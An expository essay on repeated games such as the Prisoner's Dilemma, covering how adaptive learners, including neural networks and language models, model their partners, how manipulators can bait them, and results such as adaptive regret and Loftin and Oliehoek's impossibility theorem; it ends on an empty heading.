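# Fast adaptation to a partner's changes as an opening for manipulation

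## Repeated games and agents that model their partners

An agent that deals with the same partner many times usually does better if it adjusts to what the partner does, but adjusting also lets the partner manipulate it. The partner can cooperate until the agent relies on it and then defect, and the fewer friendly moves it takes to win that reliance, the less the partner has to give up. An agent that responds slowly is harder to exploit this way, but it keeps shunning a partner whose behaviour has really improved. Game theorists, economists and computer scientists have studied this problem, mostly with small repeated games. Here, the learner is the agent that adjusts its play, and the partner is the other agent, whatever its intentions. A manipulator is a partner that chooses its moves for their effect on the learner's later behaviour, at the learner's expense.

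### The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and their points depend on both choices (the learner's come first in each cell):

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Learner defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each payoff has a traditional letter. When one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector earns the temptation payoff, T = 5, and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff, S = 0. Mutual cooperation earns each player the reward, R = 3, and mutual defection earns each the punishment, P = 1. Defection earns more whichever move the other player makes (5 rather than 3 against cooperation, 1 rather than 0 against defection), so two players who each follow their own interest in a single round get 1 each, when they could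 have had 3 each by cooperating.

In a repeated game, a player can react to the other player's earlier moves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* lists more than two dozen strategies, of which three matter most here. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects for the rest of the game. Win-stay lose-shift, also called Pavlov, cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects if they made different ones. It therefore repeats a move that earned 5 or 3 and switches after a 1 or a 0.

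The third rule, win-stay lose-shift, helps players return to cooperation after a mistake. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the two then take turns defecting on each other and average 2.5 points a round. After the same accident, two win-stay lose-shift players both defect in the next round and cooperate again in the one after. *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993) gives this recovery as one reason for the rule's success in evolutionary simulations. The other reason is that the rule exploits players who cooperate unconditionally. A win-stay lose-shift player that defects once by accident against such a partner earns 5 points and keeps defecting.

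Cooperation can be the better choice in a repeated game because defecting now can lower a player's later payoffs. Suppose there is a chance δ of another round after each one, and the partner plays grim trigger, cooperating until the other player defects and defecting from then on. Permanent cooperation is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). Defection earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is worth at least as much whenever δ is at least one half. Against tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, a player can also defect once, cooperate in the next round for a payoff of 0, and then return to mutual cooperation. Cooperating throughout is worth at least as much as this only if δ is at least two thirds.

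The argument fails if the players know which round is the last. Both defect in that round because nothing follows it. Their choices in the round before then can't affect what follows, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first round. People don't behave like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, they play long games of fixed length much as they play games of uncertain length, except in the final few rounds.

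A learner's best response, the behaviour that earns it the most, therefore depends on its partner's strategy. If the game is likely to continue, the best response to tit-for-tat or grim trigger is to cooperate. The best response to a partner that always defects or always cooperates is to defect. The learner has to work out which of these partners it faces from the moves alone.

### Counting past moves

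The oldest methods for modelling a partner are simple. Cournot assumed in 1838 that each player expects the other to repeat its last move. In fictitious play, which dates to Brown's work in 1951, the learner counts all the partner's past moves, treats their frequencies as the probabilities of the next move, and plays the best response. Computer scientists call the same rule follow-the-leader or empirical risk minimisation, and describe it as choosing the action that would have earned the most in total against the partner's past moves. Apart from ties, the two descriptions always lead to the same action, because the expected payoff in fictitious play is that total divided by the number of rounds.

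In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a learner that counts its partner's past moves and looks one round ahead will always defect, because defection gives a higher payoff against either move. Ozdaglar (2005), in *Learning in Games*, works through a game in which one player has a dominant action like this, and that player's choice stays the same as the counts change. The counts can affect the learner's choice in a small trust game, where the learner trusts or stays out and the partner simultaneously cooperates or defects. If the learner stays out, both get 0. If the learner trusts and the partner cooperates, each gets 1. If the partner defects instead, the learner loses 1 and the partner gets 2. The learner sees the partner's move even when it stays out.

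Suppose the learner starts with one imaginary defection in its tally (Ozdaglar's notes call these "false counts") and stays out when the numbers tie.

| Round | Tally before the round (cooperate–defect) | Estimated chance of cooperation | Expected payoff from trusting | Learner | Partner | Learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–1 | 0 | −1 | stays out | cooperates | 0 |
| 2 | 1–1 | 1/2 | 0 | stays out | cooperates | 0 |
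| 3 | 2–1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | trusts | cooperates | 1 |
| 4 | 3–1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | trusts | defects | −1 |
| 5 | 3–2 | 3/5 | 1/5 | trusts | defects | −1 |

The learner ends one point down. It sat out two rounds in which the partner was cooperating, and it still trusted the partner in round 5, after the partner had started defecting. It would not withdraw until round 6, with the tally tied at three. The tally would be the same whether the partner had planned the defections or its circumstances had changed after round 3.

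Estimates based on counting also change more slowly as rounds accumulate. After a hundred rounds, one more move shifts the estimate by less than a percentage point. One remedy is to drop old moves or give them less weight. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that count only the last *m* rounds alongside learners that count every round. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey of the field, describes a poker program that gives recent moves more weight.

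A second weakness of a plain tally is that it represents the partner as a biased coin, whereas a tit-for-tat partner copies the learner's previous move. A learner can detect this kind of reciprocation by keeping separate tallies of what the partner does after the learner cooperates and after the learner defects, then comparing them. But the more finely the learner divides the record, the fewer observations it has for each estimate.

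### Choosing among known types

A learner can skip much of this slow accumulation if it starts with a list of the partners it might meet. In type-based reasoning, each possible partner is a type, meaning a complete rule for behaviour. The learner gives each type a starting probability and, after every move, uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the types that predicted the move and lower that of the rest.

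Suppose the learner's list contains only tit-for-tat and always-defect, which it considers equally likely, and that either type makes the wrong move one time in ten. If the learner and its partner both cooperate in the first round, the probability of tit-for-tat rises from 50% to 90%. If they both cooperate again, it rises to almost 99%. This speed is the method's appeal, but according to the survey it depends on the list including the true type or something close to it. Otherwise, the predictions can be wrong, and the learner can't detect this from the probabilities alone because they only compare the listed types with one another.

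The same arithmetic makes the learner slow to recognise a change in its partner. After ten cooperative moves, the odds in favour of tit-for-tat are about 3.5 billion to one. If the partner then starts defecting constantly while the learner keeps cooperating, it takes ten defections in a row to bring the odds back to even. The learner's list of possible partners includes none that change strategy, so it can only treat the defections as slips.

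The learner also can't tell some types apart just by watching. Tit-for-tat, grim trigger and an unconditional cooperator all cooperate as long as the learner does. A single trial defection would distinguish the unconditional cooperator from the other two. It would be worth making if the partner turned out to be an unconditional cooperator, but against grim trigger it would end cooperation permanently.

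*Belief Learning*, an encyclopedia article on these models, shows that the counting in fictitious play is a special case of Bayesian inference, in which the learner is certain that its partner picks each move at random with fixed but unknown probabilities. The article also reports a result by Kalai and Lehrer. If each player gives some positive probability, however tiny, to the other's actual strategy, and each plays a best response to its own beliefs, their forecasts of play eventually become as good as if they knew that strategy. The theorem doesn't cover a learner that gives the actual strategy zero probability.

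### Networks that adapt within an episode

A neural network can learn this kind of inference without a hand-written tally or list. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained sequence models (networks that predict what comes next in a sequence) on 100-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Many of the partners followed simple rules defined by five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The networks were not told which rule they faced. After training on this variety of partners, they could identify a partner from the early rounds and switch to the best response within the same game, with no change to their internal weights, which is called in-context learning. This ability also left them open to extortion, in which a partner makes cooperation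 the learner's best response while keeping most of the gains.

Language models adapt in a similar way when the history of play is in their prompt. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Das and Dube (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model play 250 games of thirty rounds against five fixed strategies, showing it only the last ten rounds each time. After every sentence of the model's written reasoning, they measured which strategy it was inclined to name for its partner and which move it was inclined to make. The model generally formed a judgement about its partner before it chose a move. In one game against a partner that always cooperated, the model cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the rest of the game, which is the best response to such a partner.

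The model did worse against tit-for-tat. In almost half of those rounds it ended up with the wrong idea of its partner, and in 94.6% of the rounds it got wrong, it had the right answer earlier in its reasoning and dropped it. Once mutual defections filled the ten-round window, the model increasingly took tit-for-tat for a constant defector and kept defecting. Ten rounds of mutual defection look the same from either partner, so some of this isn't a reasoning error. But the model also expressed less and less doubt as the games went on, whether or not it was right.

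Studies disagree about how close this comes to Bayesian inference. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) treats language-model agents as approximately Bayesian, citing earlier theory and experiments in repeated, stationary settings, where the process generating the data doesn't change. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) examined the internal states of three open-weight models and found a rougher approximation. The estimates of the partner that they decoded from those states were mostly more accurate than the models' answers when prompted. But the decoded estimates gave too much weight to the first and latest moves, and over long games the updates drifted away from Bayes' rule. Both this study and Das and Dube's needed access to model internals, so they relied mainly on modest open-weight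 models, and stronger ones may well make smaller errors. Even so, overweighting the first and latest moves could leave an agent open to manipulation, because its partner chooses when to be friendly.

### Safety value, Stackelberg value and regret

The most cautious benchmark for measuring how much a learner has lost to a manipulator is the safety value, the average payoff a player can guarantee itself whatever the partner does. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, it is 0, and a player secures it by choosing each move a third of the time. It is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, since a player who always defects never gets less, and 0 in the trust game. A player that aims only for safety can still do poorly. The purely random rock-paper-scissors player was almost impossible to exploit but exploited nobody, and McCracken and Bowling (2004) note in *Safe Strategies for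 Agent Modelling in Games* that it came 20th of 25 in a tournament of programs.

A player's Stackelberg value is the most it can earn by announcing a fixed, possibly random, strategy to which the other player best-responds. Without an announcement, the partner in the trust game has every reason to defect, so the learner stays out and the partner gets 0. If the partner can credibly announce that it will cooperate slightly more than half the time, trusting becomes just worthwhile for the learner, and the partner earns close to ½ × 1 + ½ × 2 = 1.5 a round, which is its Stackelberg value. Commitment doesn't always help this much. Ahmadi and colleagues give a game whose payoff table includes a 10 for the player who commits, but the other player has a dominant action that puts the 10 out of reach, and the Stackelberg value is 1. They treat the announced strategy as the standard of non-deceptive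 play, and call whatever a manipulator earns beyond the Stackelberg value the deception bonus.

External regret is the gap between what the learner earned and what it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round against the same moves by the partner. In the five-round example the learner finished on −1. Trusting every time would have brought three gains and two losses, a total of 1, so the regret is 2. Some learning rules keep regret small against any sequence of moves. McCracken and Bowling cite one called Hedge, which plays an action more often the more that action has earned, and which can keep expected regret to √(2T ln K) over T rounds with K actions. With payoffs between 0 and 1, two actions and a thousand rounds, that is about 37 points in total, or under 0.04 a round.

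Low external regret does not necessarily protect a learner from a partner that responds to its moves, because regret is calculated with the partner's moves held fixed. If a learner and a tit-for-tat partner cooperate for five rounds, the learner earns 15. Defecting against those same five cooperative moves would have earned 25, so the learner's external regret is 10. But if it had actually defected in every round, tit-for-tat would have defected from the second round on, and the learner would have earned 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 9.

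### When past play stops predicting

Most of these methods assume that past play predicts future play. A counting learner does, and so does a Bayesian learner that considers only fixed types. According to the survey, early modellers treated behaviour as fixed to avoid the added complexity of tracking changes, but more methods now allow for some change. The assumption can fail even when neither player is malicious. Ozdaglar points out that if both players are learning, each one's behaviour shifts as its estimates shift, so each is wrong to assume the other chooses actions with fixed probabilities.

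A manipulator causes the failure deliberately. Ahmadi and colleagues use the everyday example of a pool shark, who plays badly on purpose until an opponent agrees to play for money, and then plays well. The opponent has counted the shark's losses correctly, and betting would be the right decision if the shark played the next game the same way. But the shark lost those games on purpose to get the opponent to bet.

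## The cost of updating fast and the cost of updating slowly

Two numbers describe how a learner in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma responds to changes in its partner's behavior. Let *n* be the number of times a partner must cooperate, while the learner is still defecting, before the learner starts to cooperate. Let *m* be the number of defections the learner then suffers before it stops cooperating. A learner is responsive if *n* is small. It is robust if *n* is large compared with *m*, so that a manipulator must cooperate many times with a defecting learner for each defection it gets away with.

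### When baiting pays

A manipulator can repeat the cycle for as long as the game lasts. It earns the sucker's payoff S in each of *n* rounds and the temptation payoff T in each of the next *m*, which averages

(*m*T + *n*S) / (*m* + *n*)

points a round. If it cooperated honestly, it would earn R a round once the learner trusted it. Baiting does no better than that when *m*(T − R) ≤ *n*(R − S), or

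*n* ≥ *m*(T − R)/(R − S),

which is 2*m*/3 with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Some manipulators have no interest in honest cooperation and would otherwise settle for mutual defection. To make baiting no better than that, the learner needs *n* ≥ *m*(T − P)/(P − S), which is 4*m*.

| Defections suffered (*m*) | Cooperative moves required (*n*) | Manipulator's average | Learner's average |
|---|---|---|---|
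| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 12 | 1 | 4 |

Tit-for-tat is the case *n* = *m* = 1. It forgives after a single cooperative move, but each such move lets a manipulator exploit it only once before it retaliates. The manipulator alternates between payoffs of 0 and 5, averaging 2.5 per round, when it could have got 3 by always cooperating.

The average is the same whenever *n* equals *m*, whether both are 1 or both are 50. So slowness alone doesn't protect a learner against repeated baiting. It needs to be slower to trust than to withdraw, or at least not much faster. A learner that is equally slow in both directions is worse off than a fast one against a manipulator that betrays it once and leaves, since it suffers 50 defections instead of one.

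The learner's high averages in the table are specific to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it collects 5 points each time it defects against the bait. In the trust game described earlier, a learner that doesn't trust its partner stays out and both get 0, so the manipulator loses no points by offering the bait. The manipulator's average is 2*m*/(*m* + *n*). This is no better than honest cooperation if *n* is at least *m*, but however large *n* is, it is more than the 0 the manipulator would get if the learner always stayed out.

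### What the thresholds assume

The calculation counts every defection since the learner began to trust, whether or not they came in a row. Tit-for-two-tats, by contrast, defects only after two consecutive defections, so a partner that alternates between defecting and cooperating never provokes it and averages 4 points a round. Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, describes a program called TESTER that did this in the second of his two computer tournaments. Tit-for-two-tats came 24th in that tournament, though it would have won the first if anyone had entered it.

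The thresholds also weight all rounds equally. If later rounds count for less, or the game may end at any time, a manipulator that already has the learner's trust benefits, because it gains its extra points before it has to give up points to win the trust back. For the same reason, cooperating with tit-for-tat is the better strategy only if another round is likely enough. In Axelrod's example, where each round is worth 90% of the one before, cooperating throughout earns 30 points and alternating earns 26.3. At 30%, the totals are 4.3 and 6.2, so baiting earns more. Even at 90%, a learner that tolerates three defections has to require three cooperative moves instead of two before trusting again.

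Unequal stakes have a similar effect. If the manipulator builds trust in ordinary rounds and defects in rounds worth ten times as much, the required *n* is also ten times larger. The model no longer applies when there is a known final round, because a partner that betrays the learner in that round never has to win back its trust.

### What slowness costs

A partner that has really changed has to make the same *n* unrewarded moves as a manipulator. If it gives up after *k* moves and *n* is larger than *k*, the learner loses this partner, and both keep earning 1 point a round instead of 3.

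To keep such partners without making baiting better than honest cooperation, a learner therefore needs a whole number *n* between 2*m*/3 and *k*, inclusive. With *m* = 3, *n* = 2 works if sincere partners tolerate two unrewarded moves, but no safe *n* exists if they tolerate only one. Under the stricter standard, where baiting must not beat mutual defection, sincere partners would have to persist for twelve moves. The learner can widen the range by reducing *m*. At *m* = 1, sincere partners need to persist for one move under the first standard and four under the stricter one.

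A program called DOWNING estimated how its partner responded and chose its moves accordingly. In Axelrod's first tournament it started by assuming that other players would be unresponsive, and it finished tenth of fifteen with an average of 391 points a game. With the opposite starting assumption it would have scored 542, well ahead of tit-for-tat's winning 504. But when entrants submitted three versions of the more optimistic program to the second tournament, TESTER exploited all of them. TESTER cooperated just over half the time after they cooperated, so they calculated that they should keep cooperating. If they had defected at once, TESTER would have stopped exploiting them.

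### What noise does to both delays

When players sometimes make the wrong move by accident, a learner with any fixed *m* eventually withdraws from a sincere partner, and a smaller *m* makes this happen sooner. If the partner defects by mistake one time in ten, a learner with *m* = 1 withdraws after ten rounds on average, and one with *m* = 3 after thirty.

A large *n* also takes more rounds to reach if the learner wants the cooperative moves in a row, since a slip sends the partner back to the start. At the same error rate, a run of two takes between two and three rounds on average, but a run of twelve takes about 25. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) similarly states that a cooperative strategy has to recover quickly from mistakes and still avoid excessive exploitation by defectors.

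One answer is to let the allowance grow with the length of the game. Hutter (2023), in *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, designed a version of tit-for-tat that keeps cooperating unless its partner's unprovoked defections are clearly more frequent than accidents would explain. With a 5% error rate, accidents would cause about 5 such defections after 100 cooperative moves of its own, and the strategy tolerates 9. After 400 moves, they would cause about 20, and it tolerates 28. A manipulator can hide a few deliberate defections in this margin, about 4 after 100 moves and 8 after 400, but they make up a smaller share of the game as it gets longer.

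People also become more tolerant when mistakes are possible. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had volunteers play for money in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where the computer reversed some of their moves. In the version where cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the other player 8, they compared three error rates:

| Share of moves reversed | Kept cooperating after the partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after punishing |
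|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 66% | 32% |

The middle column corresponds to a larger *m* and the last to a smaller *n*, and both changes make baiting more attractive. Some players noticed this and reported cooperating at first and then defecting, hoping their partners would blame the computer. The researchers didn't find a significant share of players using this strategy, though their method could miss one used by fewer than 5%. The payoffs also made tolerance fairly safe. With a benefit four times the cost, the first threshold falls to *m*/4, so a single cooperative move makes three defections less profitable than honesty.

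In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, GPT-4, an older language model from OpenAI, started cooperating again after a partner's defection once the researchers told it that other players sometimes make mistakes. This is sensible if the defection was a mistake, but it would also benefit a partner that intended to defect again.

### The argument that adaptive learners are exploitable

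The case for thinking that a manipulator can profit from an adaptive learner rests on four premises:

1. The learner's trust follows its partner's recent behaviour.
2. Imitating a trustworthy partner costs less than the resulting trust yields.
3. The manipulator can predict, or see, when the learner trusts it.
4. The learner withdraws too late, or withdrawing doesn't recover what it lost.

If all four hold, baiting pays. None of them holds for every learner.

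A learner's trust has to follow recent behaviour to some extent so that it can respond when a partner changes. Grim trigger can't be baited repeatedly because it never cooperates again after a defection, but this also means it permanently loses every partner that defects once by accident. *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2021) describes the same tension. An agent that commits to a fixed policy may do arbitrarily badly against partners that don't settle on the response it wants, while an agent that always best-responds rewards partners who insist on an unfair deal. Theorems also rule out a learner that does well against every kind of partner. Safeguards that target the reliance on recent behaviour make trust depend on something harder to produce than a run of good moves, such as a long record or a commitment the partner can't easily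 break.

How much a manipulator gives up by imitating a cooperative partner depends on the payoffs and the two delays. It gives up a significant amount against tit-for-tat in a long Prisoner's Dilemma, but nothing in the trust game. How well imitation works also depends on how many learners fall for it. One program in Axelrod's second tournament began cooperatively and then tested how much it could get away with. It came 49th because other programs punished it. But when Axelrod recalculated the results with five times the weight on programs resembling one of its victims, it came first and tit-for-tat came second. A learner can make a manipulator give up more by requiring more cooperative moves before trusting a partner, and can reduce what the manipulator gains from that trust by starting with small stakes.

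It is harder than it looks to stop a manipulator from predicting when a learner will trust it. The learner might keep *n* secret or choose it at random, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma its own cooperation shows when it has started to trust. The manipulator can keep cooperating until the learner cooperates, then defect in the next round. The extra round earns the manipulator R, the same as honest cooperation would, so whether baiting beats honesty still depends only on the averages of *n* and *m*. The manipulator also does not need to know the learner's rule in advance. For learners that respond to counts of past moves, Ahmadi and colleagues give an algorithm that learns to deceive them with a payoff close to the best possible. Randomness should help more where the learner can conceal its trust. But secrecy also hurts sincere partners, who are more likely to persist through *n* unrewarded moves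 if they know how many there will be.

Of the conditions that manipulation depends on, a learner has most control over how late it withdraws cooperation. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* points out that a defector facing tit-for-tat must accept the sucker's payoff to resume cooperation, which cancels its extra gain. A partner that never resumes cooperation keeps the gain but finishes only 5 points ahead. Axelrod began his project believing that one should be slow to anger and ended it recommending a quick response, because a partner that gets away with defecting learns that defection is rewarded.

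Axelrod's tournaments don't settle which strategy is best. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) reports a much larger tournament in which tit-for-tat didn't win and the best program from his second tournament came 16th. The case for withdrawing quickly doesn't depend on those rankings, though, since every extra defection raises the *n* a learner needs. Defections that the learner hasn't yet noticed also count towards *m*, so a learner that reacts instantly but checks its partner's conduct only every ten rounds can still suffer ten defections. Where one betrayal does permanent damage, even *m* = 1 is too many, and the learner needs a limit on what it can lose or a punishment severe enough to deter the first defection.

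### Why better statistics can't expose a perfect imitation

Suppose a learner assigns a 50% chance to its partner being a near-constant defector, 40% to a sincere cooperator, and 10% to an imitator that will behave exactly like the sincere cooperator until the learner trusts it. The partner then cooperates for a long time. Under Bayes' rule, the probability of the defector soon falls close to zero, leaving about an 80% chance that the partner is sincere and a 20% chance that it is an imitator. The odds between those two are still four to one, as at the start, because each cooperative move was equally likely from either and so didn't help the learner tell them apart.

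A more sophisticated model of the moves would reach the same answer because it would have the same evidence. A learner that did not consider the imitator as a possibility would do worse, because it would become almost certain that its partner was sincere.

Fudenberg and colleagues faced a harmless version of this problem when they tried to identify their volunteers' strategies, since many strategies look alike while both players cooperate. Errors helped by creating situations in which the strategies called for different moves. Errors would also expose an imitator that reacted to them differently from a sincere partner, but not one that copied those reactions as well.

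Asking for a larger *n* can still help by deterring manipulators. If any manipulator would lose more by making twelve unrewarded moves than it could gain afterwards, only sincere partners will make them, so making them is good evidence of sincerity. To draw that inference, the learner has to know what the manipulator stands to gain. If the learner has underestimated that gain, a long run of cooperation is very weak evidence of sincerity.

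Trusting a partner can still be right. Suppose the learner that is 80% sure expects to gain 10 points from a sincere partner over the rest of the game. Its expected gain is 8 points, which outweighs a 20% chance of betrayal if it would lose less than 40 points when betrayed. The learner can't become more certain by watching, but it may be able to keep the possible loss below 40 points, which is the idea behind bounded credit.

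## Why no learning rule suits every changing partner

A learner that doesn't know its partner's strategy has to experiment, and it can't undo some of its experiments. Powers and Shoham, in *Learning against opponents with bounded memory* (2005), describe a simple case in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The partner is either an unconditional cooperator or a grim-trigger player, and the learner can find out which only by defecting. The best response earns 5 points a round against the unconditional cooperator and 3 against grim trigger, but no learner can guarantee both. If the partner plays grim trigger, that defection limits the learner to at most 1 point a round from then on.

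Deciding at random whether to run this test doesn't help much. A learner that runs it with probability *p* falls short of the best response by an average of 2(1 − *p*) points a round against the unconditional cooperator and 2*p* against grim trigger. With *p* = 1/2, it loses an average of 1 point a round against either, and no other rule has a smaller worst case. In a harsher version, *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems* (Powers, Shoham and Vu, 2006) replaces the unconditional cooperator with a partner that cooperates until the learner cooperates once, and then defects forever. The learner can't put off the test here, because either opening move turns one of the two possible partners against it for good.

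### Adaptive regret

Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, study the problem in general. They give the learner a list of candidate strategies, called experts, and measure its adaptive regret:

max over experts *e* of V(*e*, φ) − V(π, φ)

Here π is the learner's strategy, φ is the partner's, and V is the learner's expected long-run average payoff. The benchmark is what the learner would have earned by following the best expert from the first round, with the partner reacting to that expert's moves. External regret leaves out those reactions.

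Their first example is a game of common interest, with one payoff in each cell:

| | Partner plays b₁ | Partner plays b₂ | Partner plays b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Learner plays a₁** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Learner plays a₂** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The partner uses one of two grim-trigger strategies. One plays b₁ until the learner plays a₂, then b₃ forever. The other plays b₂ until the learner plays a₁, then b₃ forever. A learner that knew which partner it had would earn 2 a round. Without that knowledge, its first move suits one partner but triggers b₃ forever from the other. The best average it can guarantee is 3/2 a round, by choosing that move at random, which leaves an adaptive regret of 1/2.

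Loftin and Oliehoek point out that an agent might reasonably play grim trigger even with someone who shares its goal, falling back on a safe action if the other doesn't behave as expected at first. They then ask whether the learner would still have difficulty if its partner always forgave.

### Forgiving partners can still be too slow

Whether a learning rule can suit a changing partner depends on how long the partner takes to forgive the learner's past actions. Loftin and Oliehoek call a partner flexible if the learner can judge any expert from a trial of limited length, whatever happened before the trial. Formally, each expert has a long-run value μ, and its average payoff over a trial of *s* rounds differs from μ by at most *c*/*s*^*r* in expectation, where *c* and *r* are constants and *r* is greater than 1/4. Earlier work had produced learners with no adaptive regret against flexible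 partners.

Many ordinary learning rules aren't flexible, including fictitious play, which best-responds to the tally of all past moves. Suppose the partner uses it in the game above, and the learner has played a₁ for 1,000 rounds. If the learner now tries a₂, the partner keeps playing b₁ until a₂ has the higher count. The learner would earn nothing from a 500-round trial, although a₂ would earn it 2 a round in the long run. After 10,000 rounds of a₁, even a 5,000-round trial would be too short.

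Loftin and Oliehoek therefore consider a weaker condition. A partner is open-ended if committing to a given expert always leads to the same long-run average payoff, whatever came before. Such a partner eventually forgives any mistake, but there is no fixed limit on how long this takes. In games of common interest, fictitious play is open-ended when the experts are fixed actions, but grim trigger is not.

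### The impossibility theorem

Their main theorem shows that this kind of forgiveness isn't enough. For any *N* of at least 3, there is a game with *N* actions for each player, and payoffs between 0 and 1, in which every learning algorithm has an open-ended partner that gives it an adaptive regret of at least

½ × [(*N* − 2)/*N* − δ]²

where δ is any number between 0 and (*N* − 2)/*N*. With δ close to zero, the bound is about 0.06 for three actions and 0.32 for ten, and it approaches 0.5 as *N* grows. (The conference version of Loftin and Oliehoek's paper omits the limits on *N* and δ, without which the formula could exceed the largest possible payoff.)

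The proof uses a game in which each player picks a number from 1 to *N*, and both earn 1 if the numbers match and 0 if they don't. Each expert always picks the same number. With *N* = 10, the first case is a learner that eventually commits to one number. Against a partner that picks at random, it will almost certainly have committed after some number of rounds, say a thousand. At least one number, say 7, must be its final choice no more than a tenth of the time. A partner can defeat this learner by picking at random for a thousand rounds, then playing 7 whenever the learner has just played 7 and picking at random otherwise.

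Sticking to 7 would earn 1 a round in the long run. But a learner that has committed to another number no longer tries 7, so it doesn't notice that the partner has changed for the better and keeps earning 0.1. Even counting the times it does settle on 7, its average is at most about 0.2, so its regret is at least about 0.8.

A learner that never stops exploring fails for a different reason, which is that it nearly always leaves a number too soon. The partner works out how long the learner is likely to stay with its current number, picks at random for that long, and then starts to match. Any number would earn the learner 1 a round if it stuck to it, but it averages about 0.1 because it keeps moving on. Longer trials don't help, because the partner waits longer too. With each new trial, the partner also halves the chance it allows of the learner outlasting it, so the total chance stays small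 over an endless game.

A learner can mix these approaches, for example by tossing a coin at the start to decide whether it will ever commit. The partner then uses whichever construction causes the learner the greater loss. The theorem's bound applies even if the learner chooses the best odds.

### What the theorem doesn't show

The theorem gives each learner a different partner, designed with full knowledge of that learner's rule, so it doesn't show that a learner will do badly against the partners it is likely to meet. For learners that might or might not commit, the partner may even need a strategy that no computer program can carry out, because it would have to determine whether the learner will ever switch again. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable learner could avoid regret against every computable, open-ended partner. This open question doesn't affect the result for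 learners that never stop exploring, including several published algorithms.

The theorem also doesn't model baiting, because in a game of common interest the partner loses whenever the learner does and so gains nothing by defeating it. The result is about missed cooperation, since however patient a learner is, some willing partner will need more patience. A comparable partner in the two-delay model would keep raising the number of cooperative moves it requires. A manipulator adds a separate problem because it may exploit the learner's patience.

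### Partners with limited memory

Powers and Shoham propose two ways around the grim-trigger dilemma. One is to lower the target to the best average that the learner can still achieve after an arbitrary opening. Against grim trigger in the Prisoner's Dilemma, this target is 1, since the opening might include a defection. But Loftin and Oliehoek show that their theorem still holds with the lower target, because the partners they consider forgive every opening and so leave the target unchanged.

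The other way is to restrict the partners. Powers and Shoham assume that the partner's choices depend only on the last *k* rounds. This isn't enough, because grim trigger needs to remember only one round. Once it has defected, it keeps defecting because its own last move was a defection. They therefore also require that the partner either reacts only to the learner's moves or plays every action with at least some minimum probability λ.

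Under these conditions, their algorithm comes close to the best response after a training period, and it earns close to the safety value against any partner. The training period depends on the number of actions raised to the power *k*, divided by λ where the second condition applies. With two actions, increasing the memory from five rounds to ten raises the first quantity from 32 to 1,024. Slow forgiveness also lengthens training. If a partner that has defected returns to cooperation only 1% of the time when the learner cooperates, the learner needs on the order of a hundred cooperative moves to distinguish it from a constant defector. DiGiovanni and Tewari's later algorithm, LAFF, is also designed for particular classes of partner, and it adds punishment for exploitation.

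Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, reach a similar conclusion using policy regret. This is how much less the learner earns than it would have by playing the best constant action from the start, with the partner reacting throughout. It is close to adaptive regret, but measured over a fixed number of rounds. They prove that no learner can keep policy regret low against every partner with unlimited memory, because a partner can punish one opening move forever and can choose the move the learner is most likely to make. In their example, the learner's external regret is zero because every action does equally badly once the punishment starts.

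If the partner reacts only to the learner's last *m* moves, the learner can account for those reactions by holding each action for a block of rounds longer than *m* and judging it by the block's average payoff. Against tit-for-tat, for example, defecting after cooperation earns 5 in a single round and cooperating after defection earns 0, so defection looks better. In blocks of ten rounds, defection after a cooperative block averages 1.4 and cooperation after a block of defection averages 2.7, so the learner can see that cooperation is better. With a fixed set of actions, this method keeps policy regret over *T* rounds to the order of *T*^(2/3), so the regret per round shrinks towards zero as *T* grows.

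A longer block lets the learner measure a slow partner more accurately, but it also gives a manipulator more rounds to defect before the learner responds.

A partner's limited memory helps the learner less in games where the players' actions also change a shared state. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) shows that the learner may have to try an enormous number of policies, even if the partner always responds to the same recent policies in the same way. With two actions, five states and four steps in each episode, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, deterministic policies. Nguyen-Tang and Arora obtain low policy regret by also assuming that the partner responds similarly to similar policies. A partner that betrays the learner at one small sign of trust would probably violate this assumption.

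### Repeated policy regret

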